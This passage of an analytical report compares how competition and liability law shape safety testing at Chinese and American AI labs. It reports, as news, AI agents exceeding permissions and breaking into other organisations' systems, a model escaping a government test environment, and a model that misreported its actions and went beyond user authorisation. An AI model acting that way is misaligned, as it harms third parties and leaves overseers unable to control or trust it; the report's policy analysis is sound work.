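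Frequent releases make losing any one launch matter less, but they may also narrow the gap between labs. In Armstrong's formula, the leader's safety level is 0.4 whether the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, or the gap is 0.02 and enmity is 0.05. Smaller stakes therefore don't lead to more testing if the leader's advantage shrinks in proportion.

Losing the race would also harm some companies more than others. A start-up that might not survive a failed launch should therefore be quicker to cut safety than Alibaba, which has other businesses. But Alibaba and Z.ai, a start-up, both got an F for risk assessment.

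Safety work doesn't always slow a lab down. Slow tests can delay a launch, but publishing finished results hardly does, so a race can't explain why a lab still reports nothing months after launch. Some safety work may even help a lab compete, for example by making a model more reliable for business customers.

Armstrong's model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, but the victims of a cyberattack could suffer far more than the lab whose AI system made it possible. A lab that bears only part of the harm has less reason to test, even if it has no competitors. Armstrong's model can't show this, because it implies that a lab without rivals would take every precaution. So when a real lab tests very little, competition is only one possible reason.

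Stafford and colleagues' results depend less on this assumption, because their main conclusions still held when they studied disasters that mainly harm the side that causes them. In that case, a competitor no longer has to rush to prevent a rival's disaster, but it may still take risks to win.

The models also usually assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. In the AI market, labs that are behind release their models too, so their low safety can cause harm even if they don't win. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a race in which the loser's choices also affect the danger. If both sides contribute equally to overall safety, neither knows its own or its rival's capability, and enmity is 0.9, their formula gives a safety level 45% lower than when only the winner matters. This holds as long as the winner-only level is below the maximum of 1. Each side takes less care because part of the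 benefit of its care goes to its rival.

Labs can see only part of what their rivals' AI can do. Anyone can test a released model, especially one with open weights, but a lab may use more capable models internally than those it releases. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines rivals that see each other's new capabilities only after a delay. A longer delay makes it more tempting to break an agreement to slow down, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar result by Fudenberg and Koh, who studied two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to advance. In their model, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, and the firms can race indefinitely if the danger is low but not if it is high.

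### What the models still predict for AI labs

If the AI race has no single winner, race models can't give a realistic probability of disaster or predict how many tests a lab will run. They still give reason to expect labs to cut work that delays a launch, particularly labs that are close enough to overtake a rival and would lose a lot by coming second. A lab too far behind to catch up gains little from rushing, so a race doesn't readily explain why such a lab tests little.

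The AI Safety Index's grades for risk assessment fit the prediction that labs behind the leaders take less care. But the same pattern could appear if those labs thought their models posed less danger, or if the leaders had more money for testing.

A better way to check the competition explanation is to see whether labs in both countries change how much safety testing they do as the gap between them narrows. If Chinese labs test equally little whether they are close to the leaders or far behind, something other than the race is probably responsible.

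## What competition has done to testing in China and the United States

Labs in China and the United States both face strong competition, so competition can explain why Chinese labs publish less testing only if they face more of it or are less able to withstand it.

### Price, revenue and survival in China

A price war broke out among Chinese labs in May 2024, after DeepSeek released a cheap model called V2. Reuters reported that month that Alibaba's cloud business cut some prices by up to 97%, and that Baidu made two of its models free to business users hours later.

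Graylin and colleagues report that text models and general assistants still earn little in China, although people and businesses pay for video generation. Foreign customers have become the main source of growth.

Many of those customers want cheaper models. The digital bank Revolut says it cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* In a Capgemini survey, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more of these models over the next year.

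This popularity may bring Chinese labs little money for testing, because a company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines may pay the developer nothing.

The number of competitors is also shrinking. Graylin saw far fewer models at the 2026 World AI Conference than the year before, when there were more than 100. A small lab that expects some rivals to fail has a lot to lose from a late or disappointing launch, and race models predict that such a lab will take less care.

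Local governments add to the pressure by rewarding companies for registering models. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 records of generative AI models that companies had filed with regulators. Dozens of cities offer one-time rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) per filing. The largest reward would pay for three of the evaluation sets that Wilson priced at $235,000 each, but Qian doesn't mention any requirement that companies spend some of the money on safety.

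Stock-market listings could either discourage or encourage safety testing. A company preparing to sell shares wants fast growth and good benchmark scores, and a safety test can delay a launch. After listing, it has to tell investors about serious risks. Shanghai's STAR Market accepts unprofitable companies but values them well below international levels. Graylin reports that the Chinese government is reluctant to let leading firms list abroad, which leaves Hong Kong as the main route to foreign capital. Z.ai and MiniMax listed there in January 2026. Z.ai has since disclosed more about cyber risk, but in September SemiAnalysis found no full set of dangerous-capability tests from either company.

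However, Chinese labs don't all compete for the same thing. Graylin found that they regard artificial general intelligence as one long-term goal among several. According to Qian's records, most leading developers build products for particular markets, such as shopping for Alibaba and entertainment for Tencent. The pressure on Chinese labs seems to come mostly from low revenue and frequent launches, not from a race that only one lab can win.

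### How much time release dates leave for testing

Chinese labs rarely disclose how long they test a model before announcing it, but their release dates give some idea. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, about two months later. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, about 14 weeks after Kimi K3, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

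A lab can test one model while it trains the next, so these intervals don't strictly limit testing. But if Z.ai had started a three-month human uplift study when it released GLM-5.2, it would have replaced the model before the results came in.

Developers of open-weight models have a last chance to test between announcing a model and releasing its weights. The table shows how long that period was for four recent models. The dates for both Kimi models are the deadlines Moonshot announced.

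| Model | Announced in 2026 | Weights available | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Mid-July | By 27 July | Under two weeks |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | Late August | About two weeks |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 October | By 4 November | 11 days |
| Tencent's Hy4 | 4 November | 4 November | None |

Eleven days is long enough for many automated tests, but too short for an uplift study or for negotiating access with an outside evaluator and getting the results. The illustrative programme of 625,000 chip-hours would need about 2,400 H100-equivalents to finish in that time. Tencent left no such period for Hy4, although it may have tested the model earlier. The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that the company filtered material on developing attacks out of the training data.

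It is hard to show that a rival's launch moved a release date. The best-known case is Alibaba's release of Qwen2.5-Max on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. It was the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most people in China are on holiday, and Reuters saw the odd timing as a sign of pressure from DeepSeek. There is no public evidence that Alibaba dropped any tests to meet that date.

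Qian found broader signs of a rush in the government's registry, where the number of newly developed models rose sharply about six months after R1. Developers have to finish a model before filing it, and approval takes two to five months, so they probably completed these models one to four months after R1. This is weak evidence about the leading labs, because the registry usually lists all of a lab's versions under a single entry.

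The registry also shows that Chinese companies can tolerate a delay of several months when the government requires it of everyone. Since every company has to wait, none loses customers to a rival that skips the wait. A company that delays a release for voluntary testing can lose customers this way.

### Shorter tests and conditional pledges in the United States

OpenAI appears to have cut its testing time under similar pressure. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

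Automation can make a benchmark much faster to run, but it is a poor substitute for giving specialists two months to look for problems nobody has written a test for. Still, OpenAI published a system card for o3, one of the models it was preparing at the time. Competition seems to have made OpenAI's testing less thorough without stopping it from publishing.

American labs have also made some of their promises depend on what competitors do. In the same month, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly.

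Anthropic went further in February 2026 with a new policy that it would no longer pause development for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thought this retreat had undermined safety frameworks at every company.

The institute found that four American developers had weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Reviewers criticised the principle that "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". If several labs are level, none has a significant lead, so a rule like Anthropic's would not require any of them to pause. This fits Armstrong's race model, in which the leader takes less care as its lead shrinks.

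A weaker pledge to pause doesn't necessarily lead to less testing, because a lab that doesn't have to stop after a bad result has less reason to avoid finding one. But the testing also protects the public less, since the lab can carry on despite a bad result.

The frameworks were already hard to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers' policies, found many commitments too vague to establish what a company would do or whether it had followed through. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54%, three times the median score.

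DeepSeek had no published framework when the institute graded it, but released one on 3 December 2026. The framework's requirements also depend on competitors' models, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains. DeepSeek compares each new model with existing ones in each area of risk. It can release the weights if the model falls below the strongest open-weight model. A model that matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model needs more analysis, safeguards and approval. If a model reaches the global frontier in an area of risk, DeepSeek has to document a sufficient safety margin before it publishes the weights.

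DeepSeek's rule on releasing weights and Anthropic's rule on pausing development both become less strict as other companies advance. If a rival releases a more dangerous open-weight model, DeepSeek can release a more dangerous one too without the additional approval. The policy does commit DeepSeek to testing downloadable models without the safeguards it uses on its own service. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that DeepSeek has not named any model it will withhold.

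### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded their permissions during tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies slowed some of their work. OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also halted external cyber evaluations, so its response to the incidents temporarily reduced testing.

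OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company resumed training on 1 October, less than two weeks after the pause began, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found.

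On 28 September OpenAI also said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026) reports that the model did worse on two important measures in internal tests: it did not always report accurately what it had done, and it sometimes continued a task beyond what the user had authorised.

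This is stronger evidence of useful testing than the pauses are, because OpenAI found a problem before release and gave up a planned launch over it. But judging by its number, GPT-6.1 was an update to an existing model, and a company loses less by holding back an update than by holding back its main product.

### Did a lead make the pauses affordable?

In June 2026 David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. A two-week pause would use up 5% to 8% of that lead, so by this measure OpenAI could easily take one.

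But OpenAI's closest competitors are American, and it had no comparable lead over them. Its main rival, Anthropic, launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI confirmed it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic kept the price the same and advertised faster answers and a lower cost per task.

Incidents seem to have mattered more than any lead in OpenAI's pauses, since each pause came soon after an incident. OpenAI was also under political pressure. It announced the GPT-6.1 decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and it had recently disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. A lead may have meant that OpenAI lost less by pausing, but there is little sign that it caused the pauses.

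Since then, the companies have taken some precautions that were not immediate reactions to an incident. Yicai's *“模型太强而不敢发布”？* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI had adopted new safety requirements that might slow its releases, and that Anthropic had recently postponed the initial training of one model. The same article cited a report, based on accounts from more than 20 insiders, that many employees doubted their companies' unreleased models were safe to make public and feared that executives might put profit first.

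Chinese labs offer few comparable cases. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, which is the clearest safety delay by a Chinese lab so far. Alibaba introduced its latest flagship model without releasing the weights, but it is not clear that safety was the reason. In July, Chinese lab leaders had told Graylin that Alibaba kept some models closed for business reasons.

Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, got out of a British government test environment but did not try to break into other companies' websites. Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of its next model but did not publicly announce a pause in training. This is weak evidence that Chinese labs are less willing to pause, because the incident harmed no one and put Moonshot under much less pressure than OpenAI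 faced.

Labs that run demanding tests are also more likely to discover their own models misbehaving. Some of the American incidents happened during evaluations, and OpenAI found others by reviewing its models' past activity. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A lab that runs few such tests, or keeps few records, may not find any incidents to disclose, and so may see no obvious reason to pause.

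### The argument that China will not wait

Some American executives and officials argue that the United States must not slow down, because Chinese labs would use the time to catch up. If that happened, less careful developers might lead AI development, and American companies and government agencies would lose access to the best tools for defending themselves. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese military hackers were probably laughing at the Americans for "cutting each other off".

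The strength of this argument against longer testing depends partly on how much the tests would shorten the lead. If a lab spends four more weeks testing each model while it continues to train the next one, every model comes out four weeks later, but the delay doesn't grow from one release to the next. Four weeks is about 10% to 15% of the lead that Sacks described. Pausing training would shorten the lead more, because each pause adds to the total delay. Longer tests could also slow training if they took many chips and engineers away from it.

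The size of the US lead is uncertain. GLM-5.2 impressed people in Silicon Valley in June by matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at tasks that take many steps. Others told Axios that China still lacked the advanced chips and data to compete at the frontier. If the lead is only a few weeks, a month of extra testing could erase it.

Even so, Chinese labs are probably not the main reason American labs hurry. When OpenAI shortened its tests, it also had to worry about Anthropic and Google, which sell similar products to the same customers. Chinese labs compete for some of those customers. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Chinese models are cheaper and that customers can modify them and run them on their own machines. But without any Chinese competition, several American labs would still be racing each other.

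The United States government has been willing to delay American models. The Future of Life Institute reports that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 suspended within days of its release in June 2026, citing national security, and later applied similar restrictions to OpenAI's Sol. GLM-5.2 appeared while officials were still debating how to release Fable 5. Officials accepted a delay when they thought the risk was serious enough, despite their fear of losing ground to China.

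Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all say they would support a slowdown or pause in some circumstances, but none of the companies commits to going first. The institute notes that every such proposal depends on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms others can verify.

Chinese contacts told Graylin they were willing to cooperate on safety but doubted that the United States would keep an agreement. They also said the Chinese government was prepared to press its companies to compete less aggressively in foreign markets. So people on both sides say they would accept some restraint if they could trust the other, but neither side's labs have a good way to check.

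OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a partial solution. In November he published some of the company's internal results on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and proposed using the measure to track progress and help set shared safety standards. If all labs reported their perplexity results honestly, it would be harder for one to pull ahead in secret. These results would not show whether a lab had tested its model for misuse.

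### How Chinese commentators see American labs

Chinese commentators disagree about what the American pauses and incidents mean. 吕 reads OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra as a sign that safety results have become a real condition for release. Yicai reports that some members of the public see repeated warnings about powerful models as boastful marketing.

Wei (2026) questions whether the American approach is safer. In *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, he argues that closed models are not inherently safer than open ones, citing the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Graylin and colleagues, an American model refused to help with the defence, and Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead.

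The episode shows that safeguards can hinder legitimate users, and that an open-weight model can be useful in an emergency. It is little evidence of whether Z.ai had tested GLM-5.2 well, because a model that helps a defender might also help an attacker.

### How much of the gap competition can explain

Competition has made labs in both countries less careful in some ways, but the American labs still publish much more. OpenAI shortened its tests but kept publishing system cards. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause but still received the highest overall grade in the AI Safety Index. If competition were the main cause of the gap, American labs under heavy pressure should look more like Chinese ones.

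Similar competitive pressure may affect rich and poor companies differently. Anthropic and OpenAI earn much more from their models than Chinese start-ups do, and can raise enormous sums from investors. A start-up with little domestic revenue and cheaper rivals may not be able to spare even two weeks for testing. If so, American labs test more because they have more money and time to spare.

This could well be true of Moonshot, which had to turn customers away because it lacked computing power. It fits Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI less well, because they had plenty of money and still disclosed little or no dangerous-capability testing. It also doesn't explain why most Chinese labs publish no such tests in the months after a launch, when testing can no longer delay the release.

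Competition may even encourage American labs to publish. They charge more than Chinese labs and need to give customers a reason to pay. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, has said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", a safety claim that is also a sales pitch against cheaper rivals. One reviewer for the index complained that companies promoted their products as safer when the differences were marginal for the largest risks. A lab that sells mainly on price gains less from a long system card. Revolut's switch suggests that some large customers will choose the cheaper model anyway.

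This difference in what labs sell could explain part of the gap in publishing, even if competition is no fiercer in China. But it can't explain why Chinese labs began to pay more attention to dangerous capabilities in the second half of 2026, when they were still selling cheap models and releasing them quickly. On 4 December, the day after DeepSeek published its framework, TechNode reported new models from both Alibaba and MiniMax. Ding and Anderson connect the new restrictions on cyber abilities to signals from the Chinese government, including a proposed export ban on AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure.

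## Product liability in China and the United States

A lab may also test a model to reduce the damages it expects to pay for harm the model causes. If American courts are more likely than Chinese courts to award damages, or award larger ones, the same test is worth more to an American lab than to a Chinese one.

### When a test pays for itself

A firm that cared only about money would compare the cost of a test with the damages it could expect to avoid:

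damages avoided = fall in the chance of harm × chance of liability × the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets

The last term accounts for bankruptcy, because a firm with $1 billion loses $1 billion whether a court orders it to pay $1 billion or $10 billion.

Suppose a $20 million testing programme, including the cost of acting on the results, cuts the chance of a $10 billion harm by one percentage point. This reduces society's expected losses by $100 million, but the firm may save far less.

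| Firm's assets | Chance of liability | Damages avoided | Net result for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $10 billion | 30% | $30 million | Gains $10 million |
| More than $10 billion | 2% | $2 million | Loses $18 million |
| $1 billion | 30% | $3 million | Loses $17 million |
| $1 billion | 2% | $0.2 million | Loses $19.8 million |

The rich firm breaks even on the programme when its chance of liability is 20%, but the smaller firm never does, because the programme would save it only $10 million even if liability were certain. Since the smaller firm is judgment-proof, tougher courts alone can't make the programme worth buying.

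Market value is a rough guide to what a company's owners can lose. At the December 2025 valuations and a 30% chance of liability, the programme would save Alibaba $30 million, Z.ai about $17 million and Moonshot $12 million. Only Alibaba would save more than the programme costs. But it could also lower its exposure by running its AI business through a subsidiary with few assets, since courts rarely make a parent company pay a subsidiary's debts.

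Cheaper tests can pay for themselves at a small firm. If the $235,000 set of evaluations that Wilson priced cut the chance of the same harm by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save the $1 billion firm $300,000 at a 30% chance of liability, but only $20,000 at a 2% chance. Weak liability could lead a small lab to skip even modest tests, though the lightest automated runs, which cost $10,000 to $20,000, would still roughly break even.

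Suppose instead that better testing of a chatbot prevents ten deaths, and that the firm would again have had a 30% chance of owing $5 million for each. The testing saves the firm $15 million on average, whether it has $1 billion or $100 billion. Liability therefore does more to encourage testing for frequent, traceable harms like these than for biological attacks.

### How American law treats AI models

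Someone injured by a product in the United States can usually sue for negligence, which requires proof of fault, or under strict liability if the product was defective. The defect can be a manufacturing flaw, a dangerous design or inadequate warnings.

Most claims against AI companies concern design and warnings, where strict liability is not fully strict. In many states, the plaintiff has to show that the company could have used a reasonable, safer design, which is close to showing carelessness.

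Strict liability also applies only to products, and courts have not settled whether a chatbot is one. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate wild mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable because the ideas in a book are not a product. A chatbot supplies information as a book does, but its developer also designs features such as its memory and its tendency to agree with the user.

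OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court filings as a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). That description could end the strict-liability claims if judges accept it, but the negligence claims would remain.

AI companies may also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what other people post, and on the constitutional protection of speech. Both defences failed in a social media addiction case. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that in June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's award of millions of dollars against Meta and YouTube for harm to a child. The judge distinguished the platforms' design from their content. Meta expects to win on appeal.

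American court procedure probably matters as much as these rules. In discovery, each side has to hand over relevant documents, including internal emails and test results. In a copyright case, a judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, according to the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson (2026). Juries usually decide who was at fault and how much to award. They can add punitive damages if the company knowingly disregarded a danger, although the Supreme Court has indicated that these should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Many lawyers work for a share of the award, so a family can sue a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars without paying a lawyer in advance.

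### The lawsuits against chatbot developers

The first prominent case was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 the judge allowed her claims over defective design and missing warnings to go ahead. According to National Law Review, the judge found that the chatbot was a product, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The disagreement is partly about what such an early ruling can settle, because the judge had not yet heard the evidence. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether Character Technologies was liable.

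The parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 (*Raine v. OpenAI*). The California courts have since combined their case with others against the company. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the motion to combine them described eight cases, five of them over deaths. The group had grown to twelve by the time the court combined them.

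These cases are moving slowly. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the judge appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August. The families were still arguing their claims in court in December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

Other suits concern harm to people who never used the chatbot. In April 2026, a federal judge allowed a separate case over a man who killed his mother and then himself to continue alongside the San Francisco proceedings (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). The same month, seven families of victims of a mass shooting in Canada sued OpenAI over its failure to warn the police about the attacker's conversations (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*). OpenAI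 has responded that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn. It has also asked a Florida court to dismiss claims over a shooting at Florida State University.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, four months after Florida filed a similar suit, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. They also say that it rushed from one release to the next without enough safety testing, and Iowa added a separate claim about how the company tests autonomous agents.

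None of these cases has produced a final judgment on whether a chatbot's developer must pay for a death. The 30% chance of liability in the example above is therefore a guess, and for a biological or cyber attack the chance could be much lower.

### American liability bills

Since January 2026, California law has barred companies from defending themselves by arguing that their AI system caused the harm autonomously. Another state law lets people sue the operators of companion chatbots that lack required safeguards, including a procedure for responding to suicidal users.

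Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would define AI systems as products under federal law. It would also require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, which would make it easier to sue a Chinese lab.

The incidents of summer 2026 increased interest in liability. *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) reports that senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, explicitly to encourage them to prevent attacks by AI agents. A week later a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue developers for damages.

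Other proposals could weaken liability. A Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies but override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A House draft by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would override such laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Most American injury law is state law, so the effect on liability depends largely on whether a federal act overrides only AI-specific statutes or ordinary injury claims too.

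The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was by then rewriting the FRONTIER Act, another bill she had prepared with Obernolte, so that it would override only weaker state laws.

### Chinese liability law on paper

China also has strict product liability, under Article 1202 of the Civil Code, in force since 2021. The victim can claim from either the producer or the seller. A producer that discovers a defect after sale must stop selling the product, warn people and recall it if necessary. If it acts too slowly, it is liable for any additional harm. Article 1207 allows punitive damages when a company knowingly sells a defective product that kills someone or seriously damages their health.

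China's Product Quality Law defines a product as something that a company processes or manufactures for sale. A product is defective if it poses an unreasonable danger to people or property, or breaks a national or industry safety standard. A producer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when it released the product. If this law covered AI models, a lab that had skipped a well-known test would struggle to use that defence.

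These rules are about as strict as the American ones. The larger differences are in damages and procedure.

Chinese courts generally award 20 times the region's average annual urban disposable income for a death, and less if the victim was over 60. The national average was about 54,000 yuan in 2024, which gives roughly 1.1 million yuan, or $150,000. Families can also claim medical and funeral costs and a sum for distress, which is usually modest. Consumer law caps punitive damages for death or serious injury at twice the losses.

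If the ten deaths in the earlier example happened in China, avoiding them would save the lab about $450,000 in expected damages at the same 30% chance of liability, compared with $15 million in the American case. China's lower damages cut the financial return on testing by a factor of more than 30, before allowing for any difference in plaintiffs' chance of winning.

That chance is probably lower in China too, which has no general discovery and no civil juries in the American sense. A claimant can ask the court to order the other side to produce a particular document, but must first know that it exists and explain why it matters. An outsider who doesn't know which tests a lab ran would struggle to do so.

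Chinese claimants can sue together through representatives, and consumer associations and prosecutors can bring cases in the public interest. But for ordinary product cases, China has no equivalent of the American class action, in which a private lawyer can represent thousands of people who never signed up. A Chinese law firm therefore has much less to gain from financing a difficult case against an AI lab.

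### The Hangzhou ruling

The main Chinese judgment on chatbot errors concerned a minor mistake. In June 2025 a user asked an AI app about university admissions, and it gave him details of a campus that didn't exist. When he challenged it, the app promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for 9,999 yuan, according to City News Service.

The court dismissed his claim in January 2026. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, writes that neither side appealed and the judgment is final. The court found that the app's promise did not bind the company, because an AI system can't make a legal commitment on its developer's behalf. It also ruled that generative AI is a service, not a product, under the Product Quality Law. The Chinese news site Sixth Tone explains that strict liability therefore did not apply, and the user had to prove fault and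 actual harm.

The judges made this choice for economic as well as legal reasons, warning that strict liability could hold back AI innovation, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*.

The ruling gives only limited support to the claim that Chinese labs face fault-based liability. Chinese courts don't have to follow one another's judgments, whereas American courts often do. A court might also decide differently if a model controlled a machine that injured someone, or if the harm were more serious than a wasted university application.

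Fault-based liability doesn't always give a company less reason to test, because a careful company can win its case. Testing can therefore reduce both the chance of harm and the chance of having to pay for it. Suppose the $20 million programme lowers the chance of harm from 3% to 2%, and also lowers the chance of liability if harm occurs from 30% to 15%, because the company can show that it took care. Its expected damages fall from $90 million to $30 million, twice the saving in the first example.

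This works only if judges regard the tests as part of reasonable care. Ivy Liang describes Chinese courts as strict on illegal content and transparency but pragmatic about accuracy. She advises AI companies to keep records of incidents, user warnings, labelling and the removal of infringing material. A dangerous-capability evaluation would add little to these records. Chinese liability law therefore gives labs some reason to test their models' outputs, but hardly any to test whether the models can help someone build a weapon.

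AI companies lost two other Chinese cases, neither of which involved an injury, but the sums were small. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes a case in which a court ordered a platform to pay 30,000 yuan (about $4,200) for contributing to copyright infringement by letting users create images of the superhero Ultraman. OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (2026) describes a case in which a court ordered the companies behind an AI tool that wrote fake product recommendations to stop the service and pay 100,000 yuan.

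### Suing across borders

An American lab can face claims from people all over the world. The Canadian families sued OpenAI in California, as did a Lebanese family whose 15-year-old son had died. In October 2026, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy also sued there, alleging that ChatGPT planned how she should reduce the medication that was keeping her alive (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). If she had used a Chinese chatbot, her parents would probably have had to rely on Chinese courts and the damages they award.

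Americans can sue Chinese companies in US courts if the companies do enough business in the United States. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in California in September 2025 for copying their characters. But a plaintiff has to deliver the legal papers through official Chinese channels, which can take many months. Chinese law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to a foreign court without government approval, so discovery may produce little. A judge can penalise a company that refuses to cooperate, but the penalty may have little effect if the company has no American property or customers to lose.

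A plaintiff who wins a judgment in one country may not be able to collect the money in the other, because China and the United States have no treaty on enforcing each other's judgments. Chinese courts have enforced some American judgments since 2017, when a court in Wuhan accepted one from California, but they can refuse punitive damages that exceed the actual loss.

A Chinese company with American interests can't simply ignore US courts, though compensation can take a decade. American homeowners began suing over defective Chinese drywall in 2009. The manufacturer Taishan Gypsum stayed away from parts of the case until a judge held it in contempt, and it agreed to pay $248 million in 2019.

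Chinese labs differ widely in their exposure to American courts. Alibaba has shares listed in New York and paid $433.5 million in 2024 to settle an American shareholder lawsuit. ByteDance has had a large American business through TikTok. DeepSeek has little that an American court could seize. If fear of American courts led to more testing, Alibaba should report more dangerous-capability tests than DeepSeek, but neither reported any for the flagship models in the AI Safety Index.

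### Open-weight models

People harmed by open-weight models may also find it harder to prove their case. When someone uses ChatGPT, OpenAI keeps a record of the conversation, which families can quote in court. When someone runs a downloaded model, there may be no record for anyone to produce. If they have deleted the model, it may be impossible to show which one they used.

Even with a record, the developer can blame a user who removed the safeguards, retrained the model or connected it to new tools. An American court would ask whether the developer should have foreseen the change. Removing safeguards is common and fairly easy, so the developer could hardly call it unforeseeable, but it could still argue that the person who removed them caused the harm.

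Free licences usually state that the developer accepts no responsibility. This may limit claims by the person who downloads the model, but it doesn't bind the victim of a cyberattack, who never agreed to the licence.

A company that offers an open-weight model to the public is often easier to sue than the lab that developed it. In the Ultraman case, the court held the platform liable even though the platform argued that it had only brought together open-source models that others had uploaded. A business that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own machines should expect to face claims before DeepSeek does, so it might ask for DeepSeek's test results or run its own tests.

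In China, model weights released for free may also fall outside the Product Quality Law because the lab doesn't make them for sale. The lab could in principle be liable for negligence in releasing them, but the victim would have to prove that a reasonable lab would have tested for the danger. That is difficult when hardly any Chinese lab publishes such tests.

These obstacles make liability less likely for Chinese labs in particular, because most of them release weights. The same is true for Mistral, and would be true for an American company that released an equally capable open-weight model.

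### Mistral and the new European rules

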